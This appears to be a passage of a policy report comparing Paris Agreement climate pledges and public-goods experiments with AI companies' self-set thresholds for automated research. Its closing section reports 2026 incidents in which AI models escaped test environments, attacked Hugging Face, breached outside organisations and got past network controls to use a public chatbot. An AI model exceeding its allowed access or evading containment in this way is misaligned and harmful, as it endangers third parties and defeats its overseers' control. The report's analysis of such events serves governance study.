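ICAO's traffic test works because governments were willing to use a published number to determine which states had a duty. In the main climate talks, they never agreed on such a number, and after Kyoto most developed states refused to accept another treaty that limited only their own emissions. The Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, avoided both problems by letting every party choose its own target. Its binding duties cover what a party must do about its target after choosing it.

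### From Copenhagen to Paris

Self-set pledges entered the climate talks at the Copenhagen conference of 2009, mostly to rescue the conference. With a binding treaty out of reach, a group of leaders drafted the Copenhagen Accord, under which each state would announce what it was willing to do. Held and Roger report in *Three Models of Global Climate Governance* that the UN climate secretariat recorded these pledges as they arrived. Nobody negotiated over them or designed them to add up to a global target. Some contained measurable limits, while others promised little more than what the government already expected to happen. The conference only "took note" of the accord because Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and other states opposed it. A year later, the parties wrote most of it into formal decisions.

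In Warsaw in 2013, governments invited every party to prepare a pledge before the Paris conference. By the end of October 2015, 147 parties had done so. They produced 86% of the world's emissions, whereas Kyoto's first limits had covered roughly a third.

A treaty's effect depends on the share of world emissions it covers as well as the size of the cuts its parties make. Kyoto's estimated effect was a reduction of a little over 2% in world emissions. Parties producing 86% of emissions could match that with an average cut of only 2.6%.

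### Which duties bind

Under Article 4.2, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs "that it intends to achieve". It must also take domestic measures aimed at achieving them. Lawyers call these obligations of conduct, because they require a government to act but not to reach a particular result. The European Union and the small island states wanted parties to be legally bound to achieve their targets, but the United States, China and India refused.

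| Duty | Article | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an NDC every five years | 4.2, 4.9 | Yes, every party |
| Take domestic measures aimed at the NDC | 4.2 | Yes, every party |
| Achieve the NDC | None | No |
| Make each NDC stronger than the last | 4.3 | Expected ("will"), and each party judges its own |
| Report emissions and progress every two years | 13.7 | Yes, with flexibility for developing countries |
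| Provide climate finance | 9.1 | Yes for developed countries, but with no amount |

A government breaches the Paris Agreement if it submits no nationally determined contribution (NDC), but probably not if it submits one on time, passes some climate laws and then misses its target by a wide margin. This rule is weak for controlling emissions but fairly easy to enforce, because anyone can check whether a government has submitted its NDC.

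NDCs are recorded in a public registry, outside the treaty text. The United States, Canada and New Zealand wanted this so that governments could update their pledges quickly. Belarus needed more than 140 governments to accept its Kyoto target and never got that many, whereas a party to the Paris Agreement can replace its target by submitting a new document. Some governments worried that this would also let states weaken their pledges. Article 4.11 allows a party to change its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", which discourages a weaker replacement without clearly forbidding one.

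### The five-year cycle

Every party submits an NDC every five years and reports on its progress every two. Outside experts review the reports, and other governments can then question the party about them. The parties also hold a global stocktake every five years to compare their combined efforts with the agreement's goals, chiefly to keep warming "well below 2°C" and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023 and was supposed to inform the NDCs due in 2025. According to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, the next one is in 2028, and the UN climate panel's next scientific report may not be ready to inform it.

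The stocktake assesses only collective progress. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, disliked any form of assessment but could accept this one because it would not judge individual states. Each government then decides how to respond. A committee of experts oversees compliance, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case when a party has failed to submit an NDC, but it cannot rule that an NDC is too weak.

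A five-year cycle may suit climate pledges, because the atmosphere changes slowly and power stations last for decades. Anthropic's automation index, by contrast, rose steeply within six months, a tenth of that cycle.

### Flexibility in reporting

The 1992 convention gave developed and developing countries different reporting rules and dates. The Paris Agreement applies one set of rules to all parties, but a developing country that lacks the capacity to meet a particular rule can apply a looser version of it. The detailed rules, which governments agreed in Katowice in 2018, specify where this is possible. Such a country may, for example, report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven, or begin its yearly figures in 2020 instead of 1990.

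A government decides for itself whether it needs the flexibility. It must identify the rule it cannot meet, explain why, and estimate when it will be able to comply. Expert reviewers may not question whether it lacks the capacity. Least developed countries and small island states can report when they choose.

Under this design, the lighter duty applies to a specific task, and the state proposes its own end date. South Korea could use the full rules for its inventory while Laos uses the looser ones, and neither has to change groups or describe itself as developed. Self-declaration causes less trouble here than at the World Trade Organization because governments gain little by counting fewer gases.

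The first reports were due at the end of 2024. According to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), 137 parties had submitted one by October 2026, including more than 30 in the previous year, and their reports cover about 85% of world emissions. More than 50 parties had not submitted one, although many of these are small or very poor states with no fixed deadline.

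### What remains of the two groups

The agreement has no annexes, but it still uses the terms "developed" and "developing" without defining them. Negotiators fought over nearly every sentence that draws the distinction.

Under Article 2.2, the agreement "will be implemented to reflect" equity and CBDR, "in the light of different national circumstances". The United States and China had agreed on the last phrase in 2014. It allows a state's responsibilities to change as its economy does, which the 1992 lists did not. Many developing countries wanted the text to say that implementation "shall" be "on the basis of" CBDR. Developed countries preferred to state that the agreement "reflects" the principle, which would have implied that CBDR now meant whatever the parties had agreed in Paris. The final wording lets both sides claim that their reading survived.

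Article 4.3 applies CBDR to the pledge each government chooses for itself. A party's new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond its old one and reflect its "highest possible ambition", in keeping with its responsibilities and capabilities. No other body decides whether the new NDC meets this standard. A state could show progression by tightening the number in its existing target or by adopting a more demanding kind of target, such as a limit on total emissions in place of a limit on emissions per unit of output.

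In Article 4.4, the parties agreed that developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with economy-wide targets for absolute emission cuts. Developing countries should keep increasing their efforts, and the parties encouraged them to move to economy-wide targets over time. This resembles the graduation rule that Kyoto lacked, but it sets no date or test for graduating and does not require any country to do so.

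The Paris Agreement changed the rules on finance least. Under Article 9.1, developed countries "shall" provide money to developing ones "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention", while Article 9.2 only encourages other parties to contribute. These two clauses led to the dispute in Baku over who should pay.

### "Shall" and "should"

The wording of Article 4.4 nearly prevented an agreement on the last day of the Paris conference. The French government, as chair, had presented a final text for governments to accept or reject as a whole. In that text, developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with economy-wide targets, but developing countries "should" increase their efforts.

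The American delegation could not accept the first of these words. Barack Obama's administration intended to join the agreement without asking the Senate, where a climate treaty had no chance of winning two-thirds of the votes. Its lawyers thought a president could do this only if the agreement fitted within existing American law and treaty commitments. No American law set a national emissions target, so a binding duty to have one would have required Senate approval for the whole agreement. Article 9.1's duty to provide finance caused less difficulty because it continued an obligation that the Senate had approved in 1992.

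Changing even one word was risky because other governments had accepted the text on the understanding that it was final. The Like-Minded Developing Countries threatened to reopen other compromises if the text changed. After hurried talks in the hall and between senior officials elsewhere, the UN climate secretariat announced that "shall" had been a typographical error and read out "should" instead. The conference then adopted the agreement.

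Eighteen years after the Senate's 95–0 vote, its likely opposition still limited what the United States could sign. The lasting drawback is that a president can withdraw from an agreement without the Senate's approval if that approval wasn't needed to join.

### Whether Paris ended the two-group system

The usual interpretation is that the Paris Agreement broke with the system of the 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Developed states no longer have negotiated limits that others lack. Every party submits the same kind of document, and its contents don't depend on whether the party is listed in Annex I. Some lawyers expected this break in 2011, when governments meeting in Durban agreed to negotiate a treaty "applicable to all", and one of them called that decision the final blow to differentiation.

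*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* accepts that the Paris system works differently but disputes that the change was sudden. The article identifies two features of the system: individualisation, meaning that each party refers to its own circumstances instead of its group's, and informalisation, meaning that other governments judge a pledge against loose social expectations instead of a legal limit. Both features existed from the start in the convention's qualifying phrases and self-declared categories. The article argues that once governments had accepted special circumstances for some states, others could make similar claims.

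The history of individual countries gives this argument some support. Turkey gained recognition of its special circumstances in 2001, and China, India and others made voluntary pledges at Copenhagen six years before Paris. But these earlier practices did not necessarily cause the new system, even though they resembled it. Negotiators could have reached the same result simply because the largest emitters would accept nothing else.

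Both interpretations are also too general, since the answer depends on the duty. The division between the two groups has largely disappeared from the rules on emissions and has weakened in the rules on reporting, but it remains in the rules on finance, where governments defend it as firmly as ever. An AI treaty could likewise have one rule for who must slow down and a different one for who must pay for inspectors.

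### Late and missing pledges in the 2025 round

The third round of NDCs, with targets for 2035, was due in February 2025. Only about a dozen parties met the deadline, so the UN asked for the rest by September. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* (2025) reports that 60 parties, which produced 63% of world emissions, had submitted or announced new targets by 30 September.

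By the end of August 2026, WAM reports, the registry had 127 new NDCs covering 154 parties (the European Union submits one for all its members). That left about 40 parties, a fifth of the total, without a new NDC a year and a half after the deadline. The parties with new NDCs produce about 70% of world emissions, less than the 86% covered by pledges before Paris, in part because the United States is no longer counted. The duty to submit is the clearest one in the agreement, yet the late parties have faced no penalty.

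In September 2025, China pledged to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035. This was China's first promise of an absolute cut across its whole economy, which Article 4.4 encourages developing countries to make. However, the government did not say when emissions would peak or at what level. If they peaked at the 2024 level of 15.5 billion tonnes, a 7% cut would leave 14.4 billion. If they first rose to 16.5 billion, the same cut would leave 15.3 billion, barely below the 2024 level. The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that analysts consider China's targets easily achievable, and that new pledges from Russia and Turkey appear weaker than those countries' existing policies.

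India's target for 2035 is to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 47% from the 2005 level, up from a target of 45% for 2030. The new target is stronger and so counts as progression, but it could still allow total emissions to rise. If India met the 2030 target exactly and its economy then grew by 6% a year, output would be 34% higher by 2035 and permitted emissions would be about 29% higher (1.34 × 0.53/0.55 ≈ 1.29). India also aims for 60% of its power capacity to come from sources other than fossil fuels, up from a target of 50% for 2030.

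India has a good case for a lenient target because its emissions per person are well below the world average. But the agreement gives other governments no way to tell whether a state chose a lenient target out of need or reluctance. China, India and Russia all chose their own targets and described them as fair.

### Projected warming

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual *Emissions Gap Report* estimates how much the world would warm by 2100 under current policies and under the pledges. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from the Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026).

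| Year of report | Current policies continue | Parties fully carry out their NDCs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. The deterioration in 2026 came from the American withdrawal and from revised estimates of past emissions. NDCs submitted between the two reports made a negligible difference. In the most optimistic case, in which governments also meet their long-term net zero promises, UNEP projects 2.1°C of warming.

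UNEP also concluded in 2026 that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. According to its summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require cutting emissions to 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. Staying below 2°C would require a 24% cut. The new NDCs would deliver a cut of 11% to 15%.

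A second UN body, the climate secretariat, expects smaller cuts. The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports the secretariat's estimate that the pledges would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, or by 9% if poorer countries receive the help on which part of their targets depends. These percentages are lower partly because the secretariat counts from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025.

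The gap between the first and second columns of the table matters more for judging the Paris system than either column alone. In the 2026 figures, full delivery of every NDC would reduce warming by only 0.2°C compared with existing policies. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national targets, puts the difference at 0.1°C. Governments have mostly pledged to do little more than they were going to do anyway. But the gap shrank artificially in 2026 because UNEP replaced the ambitious American pledge in its calculation with current American policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

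### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but Article 28 did not let any party give notice until three years after the agreement entered into force, and a withdrawal took effect one year after notice. The United States therefore remained a party until 4 November 2020. It rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, after the thirty-day wait that the agreement requires. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. This time only the one-year notice period applied, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

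In January 2026, Trump also ordered his government to leave the 1992 convention. A withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives written notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027. In October 2026, Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) described the administration as still working to remove the country from UN climate work. Leaving the convention would make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, which only members of the convention can join. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention under the Senate's 1992 consent or would need a new vote.

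American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than those of any other country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). UNEP now expects American emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than it projected under Biden's policies, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026). The difference is about 1.5% of the world total.

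The United States was still a party to the agreement throughout 2025. Its NDC promised to cut emissions by at least 61% from the 2005 level by 2035, but its government was dismantling the policies needed to meet that target. Emissions changed because of the repeal of those policies rather than the legal exit, and the agreement gave other states no lawful way to stop either. The withdrawal also counts against the idea that undemanding treaties keep reluctant states in, because a president chose to leave even though the Paris Agreement let the United States set its own target and imposed no penalty for missing it.

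### No agreement in Antalya

The annual climate conference of November 2026 in Antalya, Turkey, overran by two days and ended without a cover decision, the overall political text that host governments use to sum up a conference. Turkey and Australia, which presided jointly, had proposed an "Antalya pact". Das (2026) reports in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and proposed that electricity supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. The draft did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels, which governments had called for at the end of the first stocktake in Dubai.

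The European Union, Britain and several states especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries complained instead that the conference had made little progress on finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its faults. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources, but their account matches Carbon Brief's on who refused the final text.

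The parties in Antalya also failed to agree on guidance about the "features" of NDCs, meaning what a pledge should contain and what form it should take. This failure was less prominent but may matter more for the Paris system. The parties had postponed the question in 2018 and 2024, and under the conference's draft rules it now moves automatically to next year's agenda. Governments must supply certain information with their targets, such as the base year and the gases covered, where it applies to their kind of target. But they can still choose a kind of target that other states find hard to compare, as China did by measuring its cut from an unknown peak.

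The parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined governments can block almost anything. If an AI treaty left its measure to be defined at later meetings that also required consensus, the parties might still not have agreed after eight years on what its trigger means.

### Pledges in the laboratory

Because nobody can rerun the climate talks with different rules, economists have paid groups of students to play games that copy parts of the problem. In these games, each player gains by contributing little, but everyone loses if the group contributes too little.

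*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with groups of six players. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Players kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120; otherwise, they had a 50% chance of losing it all. The researchers fixed the payments in the first three rounds. In equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, so "rich" players had €40 and "poor" players €28 when the seven free rounds began. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements during the game about how much they intended to give.

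| Groups (ten of each kind) | Reached the target without announcements | Reached the target with announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 7 |
| Unequal | 2 | 6 |

In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players tended to give more and to signal early that they would. Others needed this reassurance because the rich players, like large historical emitters, could give the most but had the weakest incentive to do so. If everyone paid a total of €20, a rich player would keep €20. A rich player who paid nothing and let the group fail would keep €40 half the time, which is also worth €20 on average. A poor player who gave up would expect only €14.

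These results are suggestive at best, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Even if inequality had no effect, a difference as large as five successes versus two would occur by chance about a third of the time.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a much clearer result. Players in groups of ten each received €20, plus €11 to spend on contributing up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and announced their own pledges.

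When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6, and a player who held back could cost each player €15. In 20 other groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and players learned it only after contributing. Sixteen of these groups contributed so little that they were certain to miss it, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of missing it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, did little harm.

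An uncertain threshold is so damaging because, once the group's contributions are within the possible range, each player does better by stopping, even though the group would do best to contribute everything. One more chip costs the contributor €1 and reduces the chance of a €15 loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the contributor, and the 5-cent payment brings the total to 20 cents. For the ten players together, the chip is worth €2.

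If the threshold lies within a range *w* chips wide, a chip is worth 0.05 + 15/*w* euros to the person who contributes it. This exceeds its €1 cost only if *w* is below about 16. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in steps and found a similarly sharp dividing line. Groups often avoided the loss when the uncertainty was small, but almost never when it was large. A modest improvement in knowledge may therefore change nothing unless it brings the uncertainty below that line.

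AI research automation looks more like the game with the wide range of possible thresholds. Governments could agree to act when AI leads, say, 30% of research, but that would only determine when their duty starts. Nobody knows whether the danger begins at 20%, at 80% or not at all, so a government might still doubt that its own restraint decides whether the danger is avoided.

*An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), by the same economists, tested review directly. Players again chose group targets and announced pledges, and in some groups they could also review what the others had done. Review made players promise more, but it had much less effect on what they contributed. WAM reports that 90% of parties say the first global stocktake informed their NDCs, but the experiment is a reason not to take that figure as evidence that emissions will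 fall.

### What students can show about states

Students in these experiments risk €20 during an hour at a computer. Governments deciding whether to close their coal mines answer to voters and industries, have dealt with each other for decades, and can retaliate through trade or offer help in return. Their officials also have months to consult experts before making an offer. The experiments include none of these conditions, so their success rates don't measure how likely a real treaty is to succeed, even when a group of ten reaches its target 90% of the time.

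The games can isolate one cause. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what players knew about the threshold, and cooperation collapsed. If anything, cooperation was easier for their players than it is for states, because the players were equally rich, agreed on the facts, and had nobody at home who could overrule them. When a rule fails even in those conditions, its supporters need to explain what would make it work among governments. A rule's success with students is much weaker evidence that it would work among governments, because it could fail there for many reasons that the laboratory leaves out.

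### Participation and ambition

Critics of the Paris Agreement say that it gained participation by accepting less ambitious targets. A government that sets its own target has a strong reason to choose one it expects to meet, and most seem to have done so, since projected warming under the pledges differs little from projected warming under current policies. On this view, the agreement mainly records what states were already prepared to do.

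The agreement's defenders reply that the first pledges were only a start, and that repeated review would raise them. When UNEP assessed the original pledges in 2015, it projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming even if governments carried them out. The 2026 figure is 2.6°C, despite the American exit. The best evidence for the defenders' argument comes from the second round of pledges. Around 2020 and 2021, the European Union raised its target for 2030 from a 40% cut to 55%, and Japan raised its own from 26% to 46%. Both did so close to a deadline for submissions under the agreement.

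In the third round, however, governments failed to improve the outlook meaningfully, according to Climate Action Tracker, which judges that collective action has stalled for five years. If review by itself raised ambition, the third round should have raised it too, because it was the first to follow a full stocktake. Cheap technology is a strong competing explanation for the earlier progress. Solar power has grown seven times as fast since 2015 as forecasters expected, according to Scripps News, and a government whose electricity is becoming cleaner anyway can promise more at no extra cost.

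The review cycle probably helps governments that already want to act, by giving them a deadline and an argument to use at home. There is little sign that it persuades other governments to act. But a stricter treaty would probably have covered much the same states as Kyoto, because China and India refused to be bound to results in 2015, and the United States could not have joined a treaty that bound it to them.

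For a treaty on AI research, the more serious weakness is that a bad result triggers no automatic response. The first stocktake found that the world was far off course, and governments were legally required only to take this into account when writing their next pledges. Climate diplomats could hope to correct a weak round five years later, but a state that set its own limit on automated research too high might have no later chance to lower it.

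## Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

Several AI companies already set their own limits, publish them and decide what they will do on reaching them, roughly as states do under the Paris Agreement. The oldest published limits date from 2023, and by late 2026 two companies had reached limits they had set. Their record is the closest available to direct evidence about self-set triggers for AI research automation.

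### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Governments then helped spread the practice. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, among them.

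Each company had to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them, and to set out what it would do if it reached those thresholds. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would also take advice on its thresholds, where appropriate, from the government of the country where it is headquartered.

Like countries under the Paris Agreement, the companies made a firm promise to produce a document but could largely decide its contents. The commitments contain no common measure, numbers or penalty, and they do not mention automated AI research. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains the change. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four developers had already made a voluntary promise in 2023 to let governments test their models before release,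 but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

The UK government announced that 27 countries, not including China, had agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. The companies' thresholds are still the only ones in use for automated research.

### Four developers' thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets a threshold for AI research automation that can be crossed in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, relative to both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, for reasons that plausibly include automation.

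If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling the pace of progress in this sense is far more demanding than doubling each researcher's output.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months.

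Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and its 2025 comparison, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, notes that the company expects these levels to change but gives few details of how it identifies them. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a voluntary framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The dangers it covers include uncontrolled AI research by AI.

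| Threshold | Level | Duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or progress doubles | Tighter security, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Tighter security | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
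| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress runs well above historical rates | Tighter security, safety review before large internal use | Internal councils |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stricter security, safety review before large internal use | Internal councils |
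| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Red line for uncontrolled AI research by AI | Suspend development or deployment | The developer |

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which is close to Anthropic's own threshold. The same change at OpenAI would fall well short of the fivefold increase at which OpenAI would halt development, though the two companies start from different baselines. Anthropic's lower threshold triggers a lighter obligation, so neither company is clearly stricter than the other.

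All of these developers decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees such decisions, and Anthropic must obtain an outside review if it both crosses the threshold and heavily redacts its risk report. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside evaluators tested it for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defined the safeguards that would allow work to resume at the Critical level.

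### A threshold that moved

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its research threshold. From March 2025 the threshold had two levels, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its newest model was below this level, but acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy took effect, which set the threshold at compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

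In April Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made research twice as fast while other obstacles made it half as fast, leaving overall progress unchanged. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

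Anthropic seems to have made these changes more because the threshold was hard to define than to evade it. It published its reasons for each change and had already committed to writing the safety reports that the lower level would have required. But it redefined its own limit three times in five months while approaching it, and no other party had to agree. A government trying to avoid a duty could make changes that look much the same to outsiders.

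### Anthropic's lead clause

The February rewrite also changed when Anthropic must stop. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund also describe the old rule as a commitment to pause.

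An appendix on competitors in the February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a commitment that applies if two conditions hold. Anthropic must have developed, or be about to develop, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. It must also have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The July version keeps this wording.

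It would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic must pause only when it is ahead, because the appendix contains another case.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or has lost its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
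| Anything else | No duty to delay |

The last row applies when a close rival has poor safeguards or when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic can pause in any circumstances, so the clause sets a minimum.

That minimum is low because the evidence has to be so good. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each had an independent 70% chance of showing that its risks were contained, the chance that all four could do so would be about 24%. The lead condition has a different weakness, since delaying uses up the lead. Anthropic gives no figure for a "significant" lead, but suppose it were three months and the company were six months ahead. A complete stop would then release Anthropic from the duty to delay after three months, whether or not it had solved the safety problem.

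Like climate differentiation, the clause places a heavier duty on whoever is ahead. Under the climate convention, however, an Annex I state kept its duties no matter how fast the others caught up. The case of the careful competitors is closer to the US Senate's position in 1997, which was to accept limits only if developing countries took them on in the same period.

OpenAI handles the same problem with the opposite default. Its safeguards stay in force unless it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. Even then, it may relax them only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announces the change, and its own protection stays stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI's duty therefore continues when it knows little about its competitors, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay does not take effect in that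 situation.

The clause has had practical importance since 10 November, when Anthropic declared its research threshold met. The declaration rested partly on future models, but the clause also covers a model that the company will "imminently" develop. The remaining question is whether any competitor is close. OpenAI has reported an automated research intern and is pursuing a full automated researcher, so Anthropic could easily conclude that it lacks clear evidence of a lead.

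### The argument over the change

Anthropic defended the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others trained powerful models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

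*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The post's author, who takes significant responsibility for the change, accepts that readers easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Critics answer that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have made it conditional from the start if that was what it meant. They have a point, since a commitment reassures others only if they can tell in advance when it will lapse. Anthropic is at least more candid about that in the new wording.

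A more serious problem arises if every leading developer adopts the same clause. If two companies were equally advanced, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to wait unless it had strong evidence that the other was already safe. Competitive pressure is also greatest when companies are this close. The clause would require nothing of anyone if no developer had good safeguards, though it would help to keep such safeguards in place if they all had them.

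Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one of several equal competitors would achieve little. This is a good reason to release a company from its duty when it knows a careless rival is close, but a much weaker reason to release it when it doesn't know whether one is.

### The pauses of 2026

Two companies slowed down in the summer of 2026, though neither did so to comply with a research automation threshold. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using its frontier models in research computing clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for good results) for two weeks on its latest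 models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August.

Outsiders disagreed with OpenAI about whether the company had crossed its own limit. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, High for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if an escape and an attack on another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

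On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI specified stricter safeguards itself, kept many Astra workloads paused until they complied, and began releasing the model within days of the September confirmation. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

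The threshold still had an effect. OpenAI imposed its strictest security on Astra after finding that it might be Critical, and the company estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the duty in practice was to add protections and continue, which is much milder than "halt" suggests.

In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because an agent had got past network controls during a training task and used a public chatbot. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) also cites the company's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model, as an example of pacing its work to meet safety standards.

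On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it described as unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic's statement leaves open whether the lead clause played any part in the delay.

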